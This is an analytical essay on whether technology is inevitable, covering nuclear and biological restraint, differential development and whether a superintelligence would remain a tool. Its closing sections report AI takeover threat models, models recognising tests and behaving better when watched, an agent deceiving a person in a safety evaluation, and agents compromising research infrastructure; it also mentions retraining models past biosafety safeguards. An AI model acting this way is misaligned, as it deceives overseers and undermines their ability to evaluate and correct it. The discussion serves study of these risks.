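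The belief that superintelligence is inevitable can affect people who want to prevent harm as well as those who want to build it first. *On Inevitability* (2026) argues that a safety researcher who thinks superintelligence is certain will look for a way to make it go well and won't consider whether to stop it. The essay also argues that a claim of inevitability should specify a number of years, because almost anything is inevitable over a long enough period, including human extinction.

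Some people benefit from the belief that AI is inevitable. Eisikovits (2024), in *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, notes that AI companies profit from adoption, and points to American schools that banned phones after years of treating them as unavoidable. Drago calls inevitability a recruiting tool. He argues that very few people can advance the best AI, and cites reports that one researcher turned down $1 billion from Meta before accepting $1.5 billion. A company that depends on such people has a reason to persuade them that refusing would make no difference. Drago compares this with Marx, who called revolution a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet to bring it about.

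The belief that a technology is inevitable probably affects what people do, but nobody has measured by how much. If money and rivalry are already enough to make companies build something, persuading people that it isn't inevitable will change little. The belief can also be correct, since a laboratory that expects its competitor to go ahead is often right.

Dafoe, the theorist of military and economic competition, gave the best reply to the charge that such talk robs citizens of their agency. He told 80,000 Hours that people who want to shape history need a realistic model of what is possible. Their energy is limited, he argued, and they should spend it where it can have a lasting effect, not where the structure of competition will undo their work. This is good advice, but it applies to pessimists too. A model that leaves out the cases where restraint worked is also inaccurate, and campaigners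 who rely on it will give up on things they could have changed.

### Petrov and Arkhipov

Another argument against determinism is that a few people at a few moments have far more influence over history than others, so a small change at one of those moments can change the course of later history. Over many years, many such changes would make technological histories increasingly different from one another.

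The usual examples are two Soviet officers. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small depth charges to force up a Soviet submarine, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By the best-known account, the captain wanted to prepare the torpedo and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty when the Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. He correctly judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so.

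Either man could plausibly have made a nuclear war much more likely, and no theory of economic incentives would have predicted what they chose. Still, people sometimes exaggerate what the two men did. Petrov could not launch anything, and if he had reported the attack as real, his leaders might also have doubted that it would involve only five missiles.

But they decided whether to use a weapon, not whether anyone should develop it. Both faced the choice only because their government had already built the torpedo and the missiles. Their decisions are excellent evidence that people can control what a technology does once it exists, but hardly any evidence that people can refuse to create it. Small changes also don't always add up. Some cancel out, and others make no difference because someone else would have done the same thing. If Bell hadn't given Americans the telephone, for example, Gray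 would have.

### States that gave up the bomb

Nuclear weapons programmes are better evidence about development, because governments had to decide whether to start, continue or stop them. Sweden's supreme commander publicly asked for nuclear weapons in 1954, when the country was neutral and close to the Soviet Union. The women's federation of the governing Social Democrats publicly opposed them two years later. The government postponed a decision and officially allowed only research into protection against nuclear attack, though this included a good deal of work that was useful for building bombs. During the 1960s the armed forces lost interest too, because a bomb would have taken money from aircraft and other weapons. Swedish planners also had reason to expect American help in a war. The restraint, which Swedes enforced themselves, has lasted for more than half a century.

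South Africa went further and built six bombs. President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction around 1990, and the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. He disclosed the weapons publicly in 1993, and international inspectors then checked his account. No other country has built its own nuclear weapons and then destroyed them all. When de Klerk gave the order, Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Soviet threat was disappearing, and the white government was preparing to give up power, so the bombs had lost most of their value to that government.

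Giving up weapons can also be risky. Ukraine handed the Soviet warheads on its territory to Russia in the 1990s in return for promises to respect its borders, and Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022. Moscow had kept control of the launch codes, so historians disagree about whether Ukraine ever had a usable deterrent.

In March 1963, when four countries had tested a nuclear bomb, President Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. There are nine today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. This is a remarkable result, though the comparison slightly exaggerates what restraint achieved. Kennedy was arguing for a test ban, and his numbers were more a warning of what might happen without action than a forecast.

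Maas counts between 31 and 38 countries that pursued or considered nuclear weapons, and most of them stopped. Not all of them stopped by choice. Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, and inspectors dismantled the rest of the Iraqi programme after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. But many governments that could probably have built the most powerful weapon in existence decided they were better off without it.

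### Germs, clones and mirror cells

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and a convention banning such weapons opened for signature in 1972. The treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, and the US government still accuses Russia of running one. A senior Soviet scientist who defected said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were also violating the treaty.

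People usually describe this case as a failure, and enforcement did fail badly. But it is also evidence that one side can hold back alone and survive. The United States went without biological weapons for two decades while the Soviet Union built them, and it did not lose the Cold War. It could do without them because germs are slow, hard to aim and affected by the weather, and because it still had nuclear weapons.

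Human cloning is a clearer example of restraint. Scottish researchers announced Dolly the sheep in 1997, the one live lamb from 277 attempts, and dozens of countries then outlawed cloning to produce a baby. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2017, which removed much of the doubt about whether primates could be cloned. Nobody has shown that a cloned human has been born. No single authority enforces this restraint. It depends on national laws and on disapproval among scientists, including in places without a law. Countries give up little by refusing, since a clone would be born as a baby and take about twenty years to grow up.

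Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the child can pass on. Grace considers it a notable case because countries have mostly held back without any explicit agreement, even though she thinks the technology could make them more competitive. One scientist, He Jiankui, violated this norm and announced in 2018 that he had edited twin girls in China to resist HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The norm survived, but American start-ups put it under pressure in 2025 when they began raising money to research embryo editing. Most couples who carry a genetic disease can already have a healthy child by testing embryos and choosing among them, so the gain from editing is modest today. If editing could one day raise intelligence a great deal, the gain might be very large, but it would still take a generation to arrive.

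Mirror life is the newest case, and the only one here in which scientists called for a halt before anyone could build the technology. Many of life's molecules come in a left-handed or right-handed form, and every known organism uses the same set. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite set. Immune systems and the viruses that infect bacteria recognise their targets partly by shape, so they might fail to stop it. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such a cell could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and said nobody should create one unless strong evidence showed it would be safe. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells themselves. They thought the first was probably at least a decade away, and they gave up little, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules, such as drugs that the body breaks down slowly, without a living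 cell. The two-year-old promise not to build a mirror cell is a hopeful sign, but nobody can build one yet, so nobody has faced a real temptation to break it.

### Large gains that nobody could keep

One objection to the biological cases is that people refused only what they hardly wanted. AI Impacts set out to find more tempting technologies, and its *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarises studies of three: nuclear power, geoengineering and deliberate infection in vaccine trials.

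Geoengineering here means spreading particles high in the atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. AI Impacts estimates that it could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. Scientists and campaigners have blocked even small experiments, and then objected that nobody has shown the method to be safe. But the taboo among researchers weakened quickly after the editor of a major climate journal broke it in 2006, and the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years.

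In a challenge trial, doctors vaccinate volunteers and then infect them on purpose, which tests the vaccine much sooner than waiting for them to catch the disease. Such trials might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved thousands of lives, and perhaps trillions of dollars. Nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines. AI Impacts attributes this partly to how people assign blame. An ethics board will face outrage if a volunteer dies in a trial it approved, but it will rarely hear about the people who died waiting for a vaccine because it refused a trial.

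The sums are enormous, but the decision-makers would have received little of the money. A cooler climate, for example, benefits every country, including those that paid nothing, and Pfizer would not have earned trillions by finishing a month earlier. AI Impacts gives this as the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show people resisting a strong temptation.

### Whether any case passes the determinists' test

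Determinists test this view by asking whether people have ever refused a quick and overwhelming advantage that they could not get any other way. Dafoe's theory adds the condition that the adopter must keep most of the gain. The table lists cases roughly in order, from the fastest and largest advantages to the slowest and smallest.

| What people refused | Size of the advantage | How soon it would come | Who enforced restraint | How long it has held |
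| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South African bomb | Large at first, small by 1990 | At once; the bombs existed | The country's own president | Since about 1990 |
| Swedish bomb | Large, but American help was a partial substitute | Several years | Politicians, voters and rival military budgets | Since the 1960s |
| Covid challenge trials | Very large for society, small for the company | A month or more | Ethics boards and regulators | Until after the first vaccines |
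| Geoengineering | Very large, but shared by everyone | Months to years | Scientists and campaigners | Since the 1970s |
| Biological weapons | Modest for a state with nuclear weapons | Days to weeks in war | Governments, without inspections | Since 1969 in the United States; the Soviet Union cheated |
| Heritable gene editing | Modest now, possibly large later | A generation | National laws and courts | One known breach, in 2018 |
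| Human cloning | Small | About twenty years | National laws and scientific opinion | Since 1997 |
| Mirror bacteria | Small | At least a decade | Scientists | Since 2024 |

There is no clear case of the whole world refusing a technology that promised its first owner a fast, decisive and lasting lead. Sweden comes closest, because the bomb would have given a small neutral country something that no ordinary weapon could. But Sweden had a partial substitute, and it was refusing a weapon that other countries already had.

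The determinists deserve some credit for this, but less than it seems. Very few technologies have ever offered such a lead, so the rule rests on a handful of examples, mainly the atomic bomb. The advantage of a technology that nobody built is also hard to measure, which is partly why Drago calls the Mechanize position unfalsifiable.

AI companies and governments expect AI to offer a prize too large to refuse. Maas lists features that made past restraint easier, such as a long road with no profitable products on the way, a single institution in charge, and public aversion, and thinks AI has them weakly or not at all. *On Inevitability* counters that if people lose control of a superintelligence, its builders won't keep the gains and so have no advantage to compete for. It also argues that the ability to build the best AI is far more concentrated than the ability to build a nuclear bomb, which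 even North Korea has acquired. Whether AI offers an irresistible prize therefore depends on whether its owners would stay in control, and most of the people racing to build it assume they would.

### How the choice of cases tilts the result

How common nuclear restraint looks depends on which countries one counts. Roughly three-quarters of the 31 to 38 countries that pursued or considered a bomb don't have one, which makes restraint look normal. It looks rare among the ten countries that built their own bombs, since only South Africa gave them up. A determinist who cares only whether the bomb exists somewhere can point to the nine countries that have it, though one would be enough.

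Lists of refusals are as selective as the lists of simultaneous inventions. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* includes only cases in which someone had a large incentive and held back. One case is chlorofluorocarbons, the gases that damaged the ozone layer, which companies sold for decades before governments restricted them. This case is evidence that people can stop using a technology, but not that they can avoid inventing one.

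The choice of which societies count can also bias the result. In *No True Scotland*, Maas (2026) objects to people who dismiss surprising examples because they come from premodern cultures. He considers five definitions of a properly technological civilisation, based on its familiar trappings, lasting art, treatment of its people, resilience, or contribution to the industrial revolution, and finds none of them defensible. If civilisations are defined as having monuments, roads and an army, it is circular to conclude that all civilisations developed them. The surviving record is also skewed by what was destroyed. In the second century, the Kushan people built wooden towers 400 to 700 feet tall at Peshawar, but lightning eventually burned them down completely.

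Maas would admit all these societies as evidence and then weigh each case. That is fairer than excluding them in advance, but the weighing matters more. A society that did without writing shows that people can live well in more ways than a single technology tree suggests, but it is weak evidence of what two companies will do when each expects the other to release a better model within months.

A better test would start with a list, made before anyone knew the outcomes, of technologies that experts considered feasible and hugely advantageous. It would then count how many of them were built. Nobody has done this thoroughly. Until someone does, the surest finding is the narrower one that governments and scientists have often refused technologies whose advantage was slow, shared or replaceable.

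## The view that the order of inventions can be chosen

People may be able to steer technology by influencing which inventions come first, even if someone eventually makes every useful one. The order matters because a weapon does much less damage if a defence against it already exists.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this strategy *differential technological development* in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002). He thought that nobody could reliably stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that people could affect how fast technologies develop and perhaps in what order. He therefore advised slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers posed by other technologies. In biology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons.

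Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies to hurry, which now looks odd. He expected people to face its dangers sooner or later anyway and thought it could help with other threats, such as self-replicating nanomachines. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), the physicist Michael Nielsen objects that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. He also wonders whether the technologies people call protective depend on their worries at the time, which for many in 2002 included nanotechnology.

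Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues published what they believe is the first full academic treatment of the idea in 2022. Their co-authors included Sandberg and Allan Dafoe, so even a theorist of military and economic competition sees some room to choose the order. They describe three sorts of technology worth advancing:

- *Safety technologies* change the risky technology itself. In the 1960s the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with locks that need a code. The military resented them, and officers may have set the codes to all zeros.
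- *Defensive technologies* leave the risky technology alone and reduce the harm it does, as vaccines do with germs.
- *Substitute technologies* provide the same benefit with less risk. Solar panels can replace coal, and their price has fallen by about 20 percent with every doubling of the total number shipped. Ten doublings at that rate bring the price down to about a tenth, so early subsidies can have a large effect later.

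The strategy works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and change its timing. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al, 2024), concludes that both are sometimes possible.

Building a defence also takes less agreement than imposing a ban. Suppose 20 laboratories could each release something dangerous, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Sandberg points out that the same arithmetic helps defenders. If 20 funders each have a 5 percent chance of paying for a vaccine, the chance that at least one will is also about 64 percent.

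### A code-breaker and its defence

Quantum computers use quantum physics to do some calculations extremely fast. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large one could break the encryption that protects most bank transfers and private messages. Cryptographers designed new codes to resist such a machine, and the US standards institute published its first approved set in August 2024, before anyone had built a quantum computer large enough to break the old ones.

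To see why the order matters, suppose the code-breaking machine arrives in year 15, replacing the old encryption takes five years, and a secret matters for ten years after someone sends it. Spies can record scrambled messages now and read them once they have the machine.

Both technologies exist by year 20 whether the replacement starts now or only when the machine arrives. If it starts now, it finishes in year 5. The last message in the old code stops mattering in year 15, just as the machine arrives, so the spies learn nothing useful. If it starts only when the machine arrives, it finishes in year 20, and the spies can read all fifteen years of messages sent between year 5 and year 20 while they still matter.

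This is an unusually favourable case. Cryptographers knew about the threat decades ahead, and they didn't need a quantum computer to design the defence.

Sandberg's historical examples are less clear-cut. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and thinks the reverse order would have prevented the epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas. Smallpox inoculation appears in Chinese records from 1549 and may be centuries older. But preventing the epidemics would also have required the Spanish to vaccinate the people they were conquering. He also imagines rockets coming before nuclear weapons, which might have allowed settlements off Earth to survive a nuclear war. But missiles would then have already existed to deliver the first nuclear bombs.

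### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, turned the strategy into a political programme in an essay in late 2023. According to Fortune (2023), the 10,000-word essay responded to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but wants to accelerate defensive technology in particular, without giving more power to a central authority. He calls this *d/acc*, for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration.

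In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) imagines a pandemic in 2042. Buildings already filter their air, and people carry pocket testers that detect the virus. About 60 percent of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected, and the outbreak ends within two months. Suppose, for illustration, that each infected person would otherwise infect three others. If filters halve that to 1.5 and 60 percent of people stop passing the virus on, the number falls to 0.6. The outbreak then dies out for the same reason a nuclear chain reaction does when *k* is below 1.

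Buterin insists on decentralization because he thinks central institutions are often the source of the danger. He notes that government-funded research may have caused the Covid pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. He also thinks that free societies do best when defence is easy, because people who can't protect themselves tend to end up ruled by whoever is strongest.

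The criticism he found most compelling came from people in AI safety. They agreed that his plan would be good if the world had fifty years, but thought human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three years after that. In that case, building defences would not be enough, and someone would also have to slow the dangerous work.

Buterin largely accepted this. He would start with legal liability for AI's users and developers, and perhaps for the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks, which would give them a reason to secure it. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all approved their use every week. The faster AI improves, the more defensive acceleration depends on being able to restrict compute in this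 way, which requires the kind of agreement that the strategy was supposed to do without.

### The urn of inventions

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck, and adds that people can't un-invent a technology.

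Bostrom's main thought experiment is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had required only a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass instead of several kilograms of fissile material. Szilard might have tried to keep the secret, but others would have rediscovered it. A government could have closed every physics department, but students would have tried to guess why. Nobody could have confiscated all the world's glass and metal. If one person in a million were determined to destroy a city whatever the punishment, there would be about 8,000 such people today.

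The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop every individual, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as killing 15 percent of the world's population or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade.

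Easy destruction is only one way the world could be vulnerable. A technology could give an advantage to whichever state attacked first, as nuclear weapons might have done if submarines had been easy to find. It could give millions of people an incentive to do small amounts of damage that add up, as a far worse form of global warming would. Or it could accidentally cause a catastrophe after careful people had judged it safe.

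Choosing a better order can help with some of these dangers. For example, Bostrom advises scientists not to work on enriching uranium with lasers, because a cheaper and smaller process would make bombs easier to build but only slightly reduce the price of electricity. He admits, however, that delay doesn't solve the problem if no one ever develops an adequate defence.

For the remaining cases, he says the world would need extremely effective policing, a strong form of global governance, or both. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones, AI monitors the recordings, and officers intervene when it flags something suspicious. He calculates that monitoring everyone would take less than 1 percent of world output if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year. Governments might also have to build the system before they knew they needed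 it, because a dangerous discovery could spread within days.

This is an alarming remedy, and Bostrom doesn't claim that the world should adopt it. He considers the hypothesis an open question. He also warns that surveillance could protect despots and that a captured world government might never allow reform. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and worries about relying too heavily on governance. Buterin cites the tags as an example of the centralized control he wants to avoid. The hypothesis is useful mainly as a warning that some dangers may have no technical defence, but it is a poor reason to build a police state in advance, because nobody can know what future inventions will bring.

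### Making the world safe instead of the tool

Nielsen (2026), who attended OpenAI's founding meeting in 2015 but declined any further involvement, argues in *Which Future?* that "a deep enough understanding of reality is intrinsically dual use", a deeper problem that sorting technologies into safe and dangerous ones misses. Quantum mechanics contributed to semiconductors and modern molecular biology, and also to nuclear weapons. A scientist who wants to use a virus to deliver a gene therapy has to learn how viruses evade the immune system and how they spread, and someone who can weaken those properties can often strengthen them too.

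Nielsen argues that safeguards inside a tool can't remove this knowledge for long. His example is Evo 2, an AI model that the Arc Institute trained on about 128,000 genomes and described in 2025. Its developers left out every virus that infects eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans, other animals and plants. As they intended, the model was very bad at producing viruses that infect humans. But they also released the model and its training code, so anyone could train it further on the missing viruses. Nielsen thinks that would almost certainly undo the protection quickly. A group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt had already retrained an open language model, for only a few hundred dollars, to be far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus.

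Many of the people who would remove such a safeguard have good reasons. Gene therapists need viruses that can enter human cells. In September 2025, scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported that Evo models they had retrained on a family of viruses that infect bacteria had designed complete new viruses that worked. Doctors might one day use such viruses to treat infections that resist antibiotics. Nielsen expects armies and companies to build unrestricted models regardless of which safeguards are technically possible, because they will always have a case for an exception.

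Nielsen's alternative comes from fire safety. People protect houses by using materials that resist fire, installing alarms, enforcing building codes and paying fire brigades, rather than by trying to make matches that can't burn houses down. In 2014, the United States spent more than $300 billion on fire safety, or over $900 per person. A similar approach to pandemics might mean cleaning the air in every building. Nielsen says, half jokingly, that high-security laboratory space costs only a small multiple of San Francisco property.

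The difficulty is that nobody sells this sort of safety to a single customer. Markets supply safety well when an unsafe product would harm the buyer at once and the buyer would know whom to blame, as with air travel, where deaths per passenger have fallen roughly fiftyfold in fifty years. They do badly when harm is slow or falls on strangers, as with asbestos and air pollution. Nielsen expects much of the harm from superintelligence to be slow or to fall on strangers, and admits that he has no complete plan for dealing with it. He also worries about surveillance, which is part of most successful safety systems. He hopes that cryptography can make it less intrusive, for example by checking orders for synthetic DNA without revealing what honest customers are making.

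The fire comparison is good but incomplete. People made matches safer by designing ones that strike only on the box, and since 1994 the United States has required lighters that small children struggle to use. These changes prevent accidents but don't stop arsonists, and safeguards in AI models probably have the same strengths and limits. People also learned fire safety from many fires that destroyed cities, and they might not get as many chances to learn from a pathogen or a superintelligence.

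### Inevitability higher in the tree

Nielsen also rejects the idea that people will eventually invent everything. He allows that the early branches of the technology tree may be nearly inevitable, but he argues that almost none of the later ones will ever exist because, as Sandberg also noted, the number of possible designs grows so quickly. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten components from 100, and 15 billion times as many ways to choose ten from 1,000. The designs people find must therefore depend on where they look, which their institutions influence. Nielsen suggested in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel that aliens would probably have very different science and technology from ours.

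Nielsen's argument is strong for particular inventions but weaker for broad capabilities, the subject of Bostrom's completion conjecture. If a million designs would let a small group start a pandemic, the group needs only one of them. Superintelligence is also a broad capability, and there may be many ways to build it. On Nielsen's argument, people therefore have more influence over what kind of superintelligence they build than over whether someone builds one.

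### Whether benefits and dangers can be separated

Even experts disagree about which technologies are defensive. Nielsen's 2024 notes give the example of President Reagan's planned missile shield, which would have protected Americans but might have made an American first strike more tempting, because the Soviet Union could no longer be sure of hitting back. A government can use a vaccine as a weapon by withholding it from its enemies. In the 1960s, Soviet military censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers used that work to develop a stealth bomber.

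Sandberg replies that such judgments are often, but not always, unreliable. People could predict that nuclear weapons would be far more destructive than ordinary ones, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Prediction is also easier when a technology improves gradually or spreads slowly.

Nielsen is probably right that people can't separate the benefits of basic understanding from its dangers, but they can often separate them when they apply that understanding. Reactors and bombs rely on the same physics, but inspectors can watch enrichment plants, and Nielsen himself names fissile material as the bottleneck that keeps amateurs from building bombs. Some defences, such as air filters that remove new viruses as well as old ones, also require no knowledge that would help an attacker.

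Beneficial and harmful uses are harder to separate in AI because one model can hold the knowledge for both. Sandberg therefore expects differential development to work less well for general-purpose technologies. But someone still has to synthesize the DNA for a virus that a model designs, and companies that sell DNA can screen their orders. This creates a bottleneck somewhat like the nuclear one, but weaker, because laboratories can increasingly make DNA on their own machines.

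### Whether safety research speeds up AI

The same problem arises inside AI companies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. Researchers worried about safety helped develop the method, and OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT. Nielsen describes most work of this kind as "market-supplied safety". It makes models do what customers want, which brings in money and speeds up AI, including the discovery of dangerous things.

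Developments in 2026 strengthen his argument. OpenAI's researchers now hand many of their tasks to agents, and an agent that lies about its results is of little use to them. Research that makes agents more honest therefore makes them safer and also lets companies delegate more of the work of building the agents' successors.

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of training from human feedback, answered this criticism in 2023. He argued that the method mattered less to companies' profits than critics supposed, because simpler techniques worked nearly as well, and that holding it back might only have led to a more sudden jump later. He also thought researchers needed to solve the easy problems before making progress on the hard ones. Nielsen calls the reply thoughtful but unconvincing. The size of the method's effect remains a guess, because nobody can rerun the past few years without it.

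Nielsen doesn't conclude that safety research should stop, because he also wants AI systems that don't go rogue. In 2024 he thought it plausible that people would need superintelligence to build defences fast enough, which is close to Bostrom's advice in 2002. A practical way to choose projects is to ask whether an AI company would pay for the work anyway. If it would, a charity or government that funds the work hardly changes the order in which inventions arrive. Better screening of DNA orders and cleaner indoor air easily pass this test, because they protect everyone and don't help any company release its next model.

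## The view that a superintelligence would not be a tool in anyone's hands

People who want to ban a technology, race for it or build defences against it first usually assume that whoever has it will decide what it does. Some writers think this assumption would be false of a superintelligence, because it would act on its own aims.

Joshua Fox and Richard Loosemore had an early exchange about this on a singularity mailing list. Fox was reading Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb and posted a list of similarities and differences between nuclear physics and AI. He wrote that in both fields people had imagined utopia and ruin from the beginning, and some leading scientists had not believed that the crucial step was possible. Progress towards the bomb was slow, but the chain reaction "went foom". He thought nuclear physics had prestige and funding that AI lacked, though AI now has both.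 He also thought there was less excuse for doubting AI, because 6.5 billion human brains already showed that intelligence was possible, whereas physicists in the 1930s had never seen a chain reaction on Earth.

Loosemore replied that the most important difference was missing. People could decide how to use every earlier technology, he wrote, but a superintelligence "has ideas of its own", and nobody would ever be able to pick it up like a missile and throw it at somebody.

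The archived messages are undated, but Fox linked to a post from May 2006, and his population figure fits that year or the next. He was certainly thinking along these lines by June 2006, when his *Cold-War Disarmament Activism* compared the duty to work on a safe singularity with the duty that some scientists had felt to work for nuclear disarmament.

Loosemore's point was partly hopeful. He complained that stupid people, some of them well-meaning, could abuse anything humans had made so far, but nobody could abuse a machine in that way if nobody could control it. Whether this is good news depends on what the machine would do instead. Fox and Carl Shulman took up that question in their 2010 paper "Superintelligence does not imply benevolence", which is listed on Fox's website.

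### The argument step by step

Loosemore's objection can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Calling a technology dual-use presupposes a user, whose intentions determine whether it does good or harm.
2. A sufficiently capable AI agent would pursue ends of its own, and these could differ from the intentions of the people who hold it.
3. Those people could not reliably correct or stop an agent much more capable than they are.
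4. Therefore, controlling who holds a superintelligence does not settle what it does.

The first premise describes how most people think about the bomb. *Reflections on Making the Atomic Bomb*, another response to Rhodes's book, takes the common position that a technology may be inevitable but the way people use it is not.

The second premise doesn't require a superintelligence to have free will or consciousness. Developers train a model by rewarding some behaviour, and the model may end up with aims that fit the rewards but differ from what the developers intended. Those aims needn't be hostile to be dangerous. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists compares the danger to that which people pose to ants. A builder who destroys an ant colony usually has nothing against ants, but wants to put a house there.

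The third premise is the most disputed. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, defended it in Toronto in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he compared a human supervising a superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising an extremely tough adult, and said nature has few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. Human institutions have plenty of examples, though. Generals gave orders to the physicists at Los Alamos, and shareholders dismiss managers who understand the business far better than they do. But the generals and shareholders could rely on courts, police and rival experts about as clever as the people they controlled. People supervising a superintelligence would have no such help, except perhaps from other AI systems, which would need supervising too.

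Even an obedient superintelligence would not be an ordinary tool. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues that people would struggle to give a superintelligence sensible instructions, whether or not it would want to follow them. A medieval king with a modern engineer at his command might ask for a better catapult, because he wouldn't know what else to ask for.

It would still matter who builds a superintelligence, even if nobody could use it as a tool, because the builders decide how to train it, how long to test it and whether to switch it on. Vinge's claim that humans set the initial conditions is compatible with Loosemore's argument.

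### Misuse and gradual handover

People often confuse this worry with two others. One is misuse, in which an AI complies with somebody's harmful instructions. A criminal who uses a model to break into a bank is using a tool, and the usual remedies for dual-use technology apply, such as restricting access and punishing offenders.

The other is a gradual handover of decisions. Suppose banks let AI decide who gets a loan, ministries let it draft their budgets, and armies let it choose targets, each because it is quicker or cheaper than the staff it replaces. After twenty years nobody remembers how to do the work, and taking the decisions back would be ruinously expensive. People have lost much of their control, even though no machine has disobeyed them. They could prevent this by keeping trained staff and legally reserving some decisions for humans.

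Neither remedy would be enough against an agent that evades its operators. A government could keep a superintelligence away from every criminal and still lose control of it. The dangers can also combine, because an agent that wanted to escape supervision could do so more easily if people had already put it in charge of the payroll.

### Christiano's warning

Hinton was hosting a lecture series, and the speaker was Paul Christiano, who co-invented training from human feedback and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes Christiano's definition of an AI takeover. AI systems would pursue goals and "call the shots" on Earth as humans do today, and anyone who tried to stop them, including the American president, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought many people might die in such a takeover, and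 that it would end human self-determination even if they didn't.

An OpenAI board member put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10 percent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He called the risk within three years high, and put it at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible. If both estimates assume the same pace, the risk must rise steeply after the first year. With a 90 percent chance of getting through that year, the risk in each of the next two would have to be about 25 percent for the total to reach 50 percent.

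These are one expert's judgments, and there are no past takeovers to check them against. Christiano knows the technology unusually well, so his 10 percent figure is worth taking seriously, but it isn't a measurement. He thinks people can still decide whether to build systems that could take over, though they might not get to decide anything important afterwards. He hopes that governments will slow AI down, and he said of the companies' work on better algorithms that "they should stop that right now".

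Christiano also doubts that a government could simply switch off a system that had started to resist. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports his argument that such a system could recruit human allies and exploit conflicts between people. If a government tried to shut it down, ordinary citizens might not know whether they were seeing a rogue AI or a government abusing its power. Donald Hornig could have used his switch to stop the first atomic test without any such resistance from the bomb.

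### How well people can oversee current models

Companies and governments mostly learn how a model behaves by testing it. Christiano said in Toronto that models can notice when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what the evaluator seems to want. This makes a good test result less informative. Suppose a model would misbehave in 1 percent of real tasks but recognises 90 percent of tests and behaves perfectly in those. In 1,000 tests, it would misbehave about once on average instead of ten times, so the evaluators would underestimate the problem tenfold. If it recognised every test, they would see no misbehaviour.

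Tests still catch bad behaviour. Field recounts Christiano's description of a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute earlier in 2026, in which an agent built on Anthropic's Claude found a person in its way and resorted to deception instead of stopping. OpenAI's discovery in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure is similar evidence, from outside a test, that agents will cross lines their developers wanted them to respect.

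The evidence that models have goals of their own is weaker. The Claude agent was trying to complete the task its testers had set, but it used means they would not have approved, so it was more like an unscrupulous employee than a rebel. An employee who lies to finish an assignment is still hard to manage. If a system were much more capable than its supervisors, it might not matter much to people in its way whether it was ruthlessly carrying out orders or disobeying them.

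People also found out about both incidents, and OpenAI paused part of its training in response. Humans have real but imperfect control over today's models, and neither camp can show how well that control would hold if models became much more capable.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They reject the idea that it is about to become an uncontrollable agent, and they don't think controlling it will take a technical breakthrough.

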